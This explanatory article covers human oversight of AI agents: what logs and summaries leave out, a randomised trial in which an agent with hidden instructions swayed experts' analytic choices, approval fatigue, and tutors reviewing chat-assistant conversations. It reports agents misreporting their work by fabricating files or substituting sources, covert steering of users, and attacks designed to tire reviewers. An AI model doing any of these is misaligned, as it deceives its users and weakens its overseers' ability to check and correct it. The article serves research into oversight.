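An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, choosing each step itself and using tools such as databases, web browsers and code editors. Suppose an analyst on a bank's safety team asks an agent to check whether the bank's loan model treats applicants differently by district. The agent fetches a year of applications, removes incomplete records, picks a statistical method, runs the code and drafts a report. The analyst is responsible for the report, so they are the agent's overseer as well as its user.

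A loan officer who checks a refusal judges one output, while the analyst supervising an agent has to judge several hundred actions. An early mistake can spoil everything after it. Some of the agent's choices have no single right answer, such as whether to drop applicants with missing incomes or estimate those incomes. The agent may also stop dozens of times to ask permission to run a command. Most of what the analyst knows about the work comes from the agent's own account of it.

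Testing before release can't cover every sequence of actions an agent might take. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) conclude in their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people have to judge an agent's actions while it is running.

### What each record of the work leaves out

| Stage | What the overseer sees | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The steps the agent intends to take | Choices within each step, and what the agent will do if a step fails |
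| Proposed action | One command or message awaiting approval | How the action affects earlier and later steps |
| Log | Every action and what each tool returned | Why the agent chose the action, and which of the entries matter |
| Summary | The agent's description of what it did | Failures it didn't report and options it didn't consider |
| Test results | Whether the output passes set checks | Anything the checks don't cover |

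The log is the most complete record, but an analyst needs 100 minutes to read 400 entries at 15 seconds each. Overseers therefore take shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The bank's agent could pass a test for calculating an average correctly even if it should have calculated something else.

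Summaries can also hide failures. Mitchell and colleagues describe research in which agents did this by reporting unsupported results, substituting other sources for ones they couldn't reach, or fabricating files. An organisation can catch some of this by comparing the summary with a log kept by ordinary software. If the summary covers twelve months of applications and the log shows that the agent fetched only nine months, the analyst can tell that something is wrong without understanding the agent's reasoning. The comparison won't reveal why the agent chose one method over another, and even the agent's written reasoning may omit the real cause.

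### Experiments on reviewing an agent's work

Seeing and editing an agent's plan can help an overseer, but the plan can also persuade them. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out, and the researchers studied the effects of involving people in each stage.

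People could repair flawed plans and fix errors during execution, but in some tasks their involvement made the plan worse. It also demanded a lot of mental effort and lowered their confidence in their decisions. It did not bring their trust into line with the results, and He and colleagues think this may be because plausible plans misled people. The agent ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model, so a current agent would make fewer planning mistakes. Its remaining mistakes might be harder to see, however, because a better model also writes more plausible plans.

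Results were more favourable in a study of security analysts, who decide whether emails reported by employees are phishing. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested a Microsoft agent that gives a verdict on each email, explains it and reorders the queue. Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many true positives per minute as a control group, and the accuracy of their verdicts improved by 77%. Both the explanations and the reordered queue contributed to the gain in efficiency.

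Bono works at Microsoft, which makes the agent, but the design was randomised and the effects were large. The task also suited explanations, since an analyst can check the stated reason against a short email. These headline figures measure the benefit of having the agent, but don't show how many of its wrong verdicts the analysts caught.

### A trial with 50 analysts

In all of these tasks, a researcher could say whether the result was right, which isn't possible in much expert work. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that an agent does the coding and calculation while the expert makes the important decisions. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial that Anthropic published in October 2026.

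The researchers recruited 50 people experienced in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect something has. Each spent about an hour working with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which used the model Claude Opus 4.8. They had to estimate how much a subsidised advice programme had raised productivity on a fictional cooperative's farms, then recommend expanding or ending the programme. The board wanted a gain of about 3% to 4%.

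The task contained five decisions, which Turner (2026) lists in *AI advice and expert judgment*. Either option was defensible in each.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Compare farms' results after adjusting for other differences | Compare how much their results changed over time |
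| Farms the estimate covers | All members | Only farms that enrolled |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Farms count in proportion to production |
| Recommendation | Roll out | Discontinue |

For each participant and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its view if the data clearly pointed the other way. Participants didn't know about the coin flips, and KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German news report, says that none of them guessed.

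Participants chose the agent's option in 86% of the first four decisions, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. According to KIberblick, the agent gave its view before the participant took a position in 77% of decisions, and in 39% the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Many participants probably had no opinion to give up. But those who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. Neither research experience nor trust in AI reliably changed how much the agent influenced people.

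The agent's lean had a smaller effect on the final recommendation. Participants were 17 points more likely to recommend a policy when the agent favoured it (p = 0.069), and 23 points more likely to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate when the agent favoured it (p = 0.110). Neither difference was statistically significant. With only 50 participants, these results are compatible with either a sizeable effect or none.

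The agent could also affect the recommendation indirectly, through the earlier decisions. Suppose the programme raised productivity by 6% on 80 small farms and 1% on 20 large ones, and the large farms grow 70% of the crop. The average gain is 5% if every farm counts equally, which clears the board's threshold, but only 2.5% if farms count in proportion to production, which doesn't. An agent that wins the argument about weighting therefore also determines the recommendation, even if it never mentions it. In the trial, which way the agent leaned on the four earlier decisions was enough to predict 82% of recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. Herdağdelen and colleagues call this analysis exploratory because they hadn't planned it.

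Afterwards, participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. When they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. The rest may simply have given arguments they found convincing without naming the source, or they may have misjudged what influenced them. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which a manipulated asking price influenced estate agents' valuations as much as students', though the estate agents largely denied it. In either case, a manager who read the analysts' justifications would have seen little sign of the AI.

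### How far the result carries over

The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, so registration gave less protection against choosing an analysis to suit the data. This hardly threatens the main finding, because chance or a flexible analysis is very unlikely to turn 50% into 86%. Late registration is a better reason for caution about the borderline result on the recommendation.

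The trial used one task with synthetic data, and the participants knew the methods but not farming. Nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. People who know their field well might resist more.

An ordinary agent may favor one side even without a hidden instruction to do so. When the researchers ran the agent without an assigned lean, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Analysts using ordinary agents built on the same model would therefore usually see the same preferences.

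The agent also improved the work in other ways. 凤凰网科技 reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with the agent, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. It doesn't say how many analysts worked without AI or how the researchers chose them, so the true size of the gap is uncertain. If it is close to the reported figures, a bank that banned agents to keep its analysts' judgement independent would get slower reports with more mistakes.

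### When neither option is wrong

If both options are defensible, neither overreliance nor underreliance can happen. The error recovery rate and final accuracy cannot be calculated either, because nobody can say which outputs are errors. An analyst who accepts all of the agent's choices might have done nothing wrong.

Herdağdelen and colleagues measured influence instead:

influence = Pr(person chooses A | agent favours A) − Pr(person chooses A | agent favours B)

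The agent's influence on the analyst's decision is measured from 0, if the agent's view makes no difference, to 1, if it always determines the decision. In the trial it was 0.72 for the first four decisions. Nobody can calculate this influence from one analyst's report, because the report doesn't show what the analyst would have chosen if the agent had leaned the other way. To measure it, an organisation would have to randomly assign which way the agent leans, as the researchers did.

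High influence can do harm even if no individual choice is wrong. Suppose 20 teams study the same question and would split evenly without AI. If they all use an agent with the same lean and follow it 86% of the time, about 17 will choose the same option. A reader who treats these as 17 independent judgements will be far too confident in that option. 凤凰网科技 reports that the researchers worry about this kind of false consensus, including in reviews of AI safety. Some choices also involve values. Weighting farms by production gives large farms more say in whether the programme continues, and the board might well want to choose the weighting itself.

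Ordinary measures of overreliance work again when one option is better than the others. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people rated four options for a financial or emotional decision, before and after talking to an AI adviser. One option was best, and some advisers had a hidden instruction to promote a worse one. Those advisers raised the odds that participants preferred the worse option roughly five- to eightfold. Between 76% and 87% of participants still called them helpful.

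Satisfaction was also a poor guide to how well an agent had done in Anthropic's *Project Deal*, an experiment in which agents bargained on people's behalf. According to The Decoder, people with a weaker model got worse prices but rated their deals about as fair as those with a stronger model did (4.06 compared with 4.05).

Herdağdelen and colleagues propose that agents present the best case for each option, or ask for the user's view before giving their own. They also suggest showing decision points during the work and encouraging analysts to state their assumptions. Organisations should decide which choices need a person's own judgement and leave time for it. People usually treat a signature on a report as evidence of independent judgement, but the trial's results weaken that evidence.

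The trial didn't compare agents that follow these proposals with agents that don't. Its results give some reason to doubt that asking for the user's view first would be enough, because people who had taken a side still switched in 60% of disagreements. But recording the first view would at least let the safety team see when someone had switched. Presenting both cases seems more promising, since the agent in the trial seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option.

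### Approval fatigue

Many agents ask for permission before they do anything risky. People who see too many of these requests begin to approve them without reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the agent developers Anthropic and Perplexity both consider approval fatigue a core vulnerability. It also cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers out.

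*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking the overseer about more actions can make oversight less safe. Suppose an agent attempts 10 harmful actions in a month. One filter sends the overseer 3,000 actions, including all 10 harmful ones, but the overseer is tired and stops only 40% of those, or 4. A more selective filter sends 100 actions, including 8 harmful ones, and an attentive overseer stops 90% of those, or about 7. At these rates, the selective filter is better as long as it catches more than 44% of the harmful actions. It can still fail badly, because the overseer never sees the harmful actions it misses.

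The Singapore Consensus describes a move towards graduated autonomy, in which how much people check depends on the length and stakes of the task. For example, Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask for a simple confirmation or hand an action back to a person who can change its details. The bank's agent might read files freely but need approval to change a record.

An organisation can't conclude from a high approval rate alone that its overseers are tired or careless. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in UK classrooms in which human tutors supervised an AI tutor called LearnLM and approved the vast majority of its messages. Students who had supervised help from LearnLM answered the first question of the next unit correctly 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% for those taught by human tutors alone, so the tutors probably approved so many messages because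 the messages were good.

### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

Mitchell and colleagues argue more broadly that the way companies design agents erodes the abilities overseers need. They start from the "irony of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are for the rare failure they have to handle. An agent's user has to follow a long plan, remember what the agent has already done and judge each request as an expert would. When most requests are routine, people fall back on quick, habitual judgements. Over months they may also lose the skill to do the task themselves, and beginners may never acquire it.

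Training could then make the problem worse. Developers often use approvals as a sign that an agent is doing well. If tired people approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training on their approvals will produce agents whose work is easier to approve but no more correct. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possibility and don't report a case of it.

The argument has stronger evidence for fatigue than for lasting loss of skill from using agents. The evidence for fatigue comes from companies that run agents and from developers who describe their work as tedious. On loss of skill, Mitchell and colleagues cite a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. But people do less of the work when a tool is helping, so a measurement taken during use doesn't show that they have lost an ability. In the trial with Chinese medical students,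 those who had been able to get answers from an AI later did no worse without it than those who had never had one. Three of the tutors who supervised LearnLM said the work had helped them develop professionally.

The best reply to Mitchell and colleagues is that people may learn to oversee agents differently. A personal wiki, jc-aiwiki, relays figures from Anthropic in which automatic approval rises from 20% to over 40% as people gain experience with Claude Code. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often when something seems unusual, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, so the rise may not reflect declining vigilance. These users may have stopped approving routine steps so that they can watch for important ones. Most of the agents' actions were also low-risk and reversible, so a missed mistake often does little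 harm.

Mitchell and colleagues answer a similar objection, that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for someone to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise, and that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. The first point is a real difference, but neither point shows that experienced users catch fewer errors, and the number of interruptions doesn't show that they catch more. Settling the question would require counting how many known mistakes people notice in their first week with an agent and again after several months.

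One remedy that Mitchell and colleagues list is to plant known errors in an agent's work and record how many the overseer catches. If an analyst catches 12 of 20, the estimated error recovery rate is 60%, with a margin of error of about 21 points. Planted errors can't test judgement calls in which both options are defensible. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers might use the results to rate staff.

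Their other remedies include grouping related actions for review, regular practice without AI, enforced breaks, and assigning approvals to people who don't benefit from them. They accept that better explanations and logs would help, but argue that these can't cure fatigue because a tired person still has to read them.

### Three months of reviewing conversations

Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) studied what oversight is like as a job in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*. They followed eight tutors on a university statistics course who oversaw a chat assistant used by 159 students. Besides teaching and marking, each tutor read anonymised conversations and gave feedback on the assistant's behaviour in at least five of them a week. The assistant answered questions rather than carrying out long tasks, but the tutors' work resembled reviewing an agent's logs afterwards.

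The researchers attended twelve weekly meetings, held two workshops and gave the tutors four questionnaires. The tutors found the workload manageable and had enough freedom in how they did it. They complained that the work was repetitive, that it cut them off from students and from each other, and that they couldn't tell whether their feedback changed anything. One said the task was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". The tutors also had no shared idea of how the assistant should behave. One tutor noticed that they had treated something as a problem in one chat and taken the opposite view in another.

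In week nine, the researchers added five features to the interface: a filter for choosing conversations, a way to save them for later, an inbox with comments on the tutors' feedback, a page for sharing conversations with other tutors, and messages to students. They also used the feedback so far to revise the assistant's instructions, so that it gave shorter explanations and hints that revealed less of the answer.

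Tutors liked the filter, which let them pick more interesting conversations, and the sharing page gave them a sense of community. Afterward, all but one rated their sense of mastery higher than before. Yet all but one also rated the work as no more connected to other people than before, perhaps because the sharing page made them notice what had been missing. They were still unsure whether their feedback mattered.

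The study had eight tutors and no comparison group, and it made several changes at once, so it can't show which change had which effect. It also didn't count the errors the tutors caught, so it doesn't establish that bored overseers miss more. Faas and colleagues' clearest conclusion is that a better screen won't make overseers feel they make a difference unless their feedback visibly changes the system. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the tutors' feedback before it affected students, and used it only once. This protected the students, but it also meant that the feedback had no effect on the assistant for most of the term.
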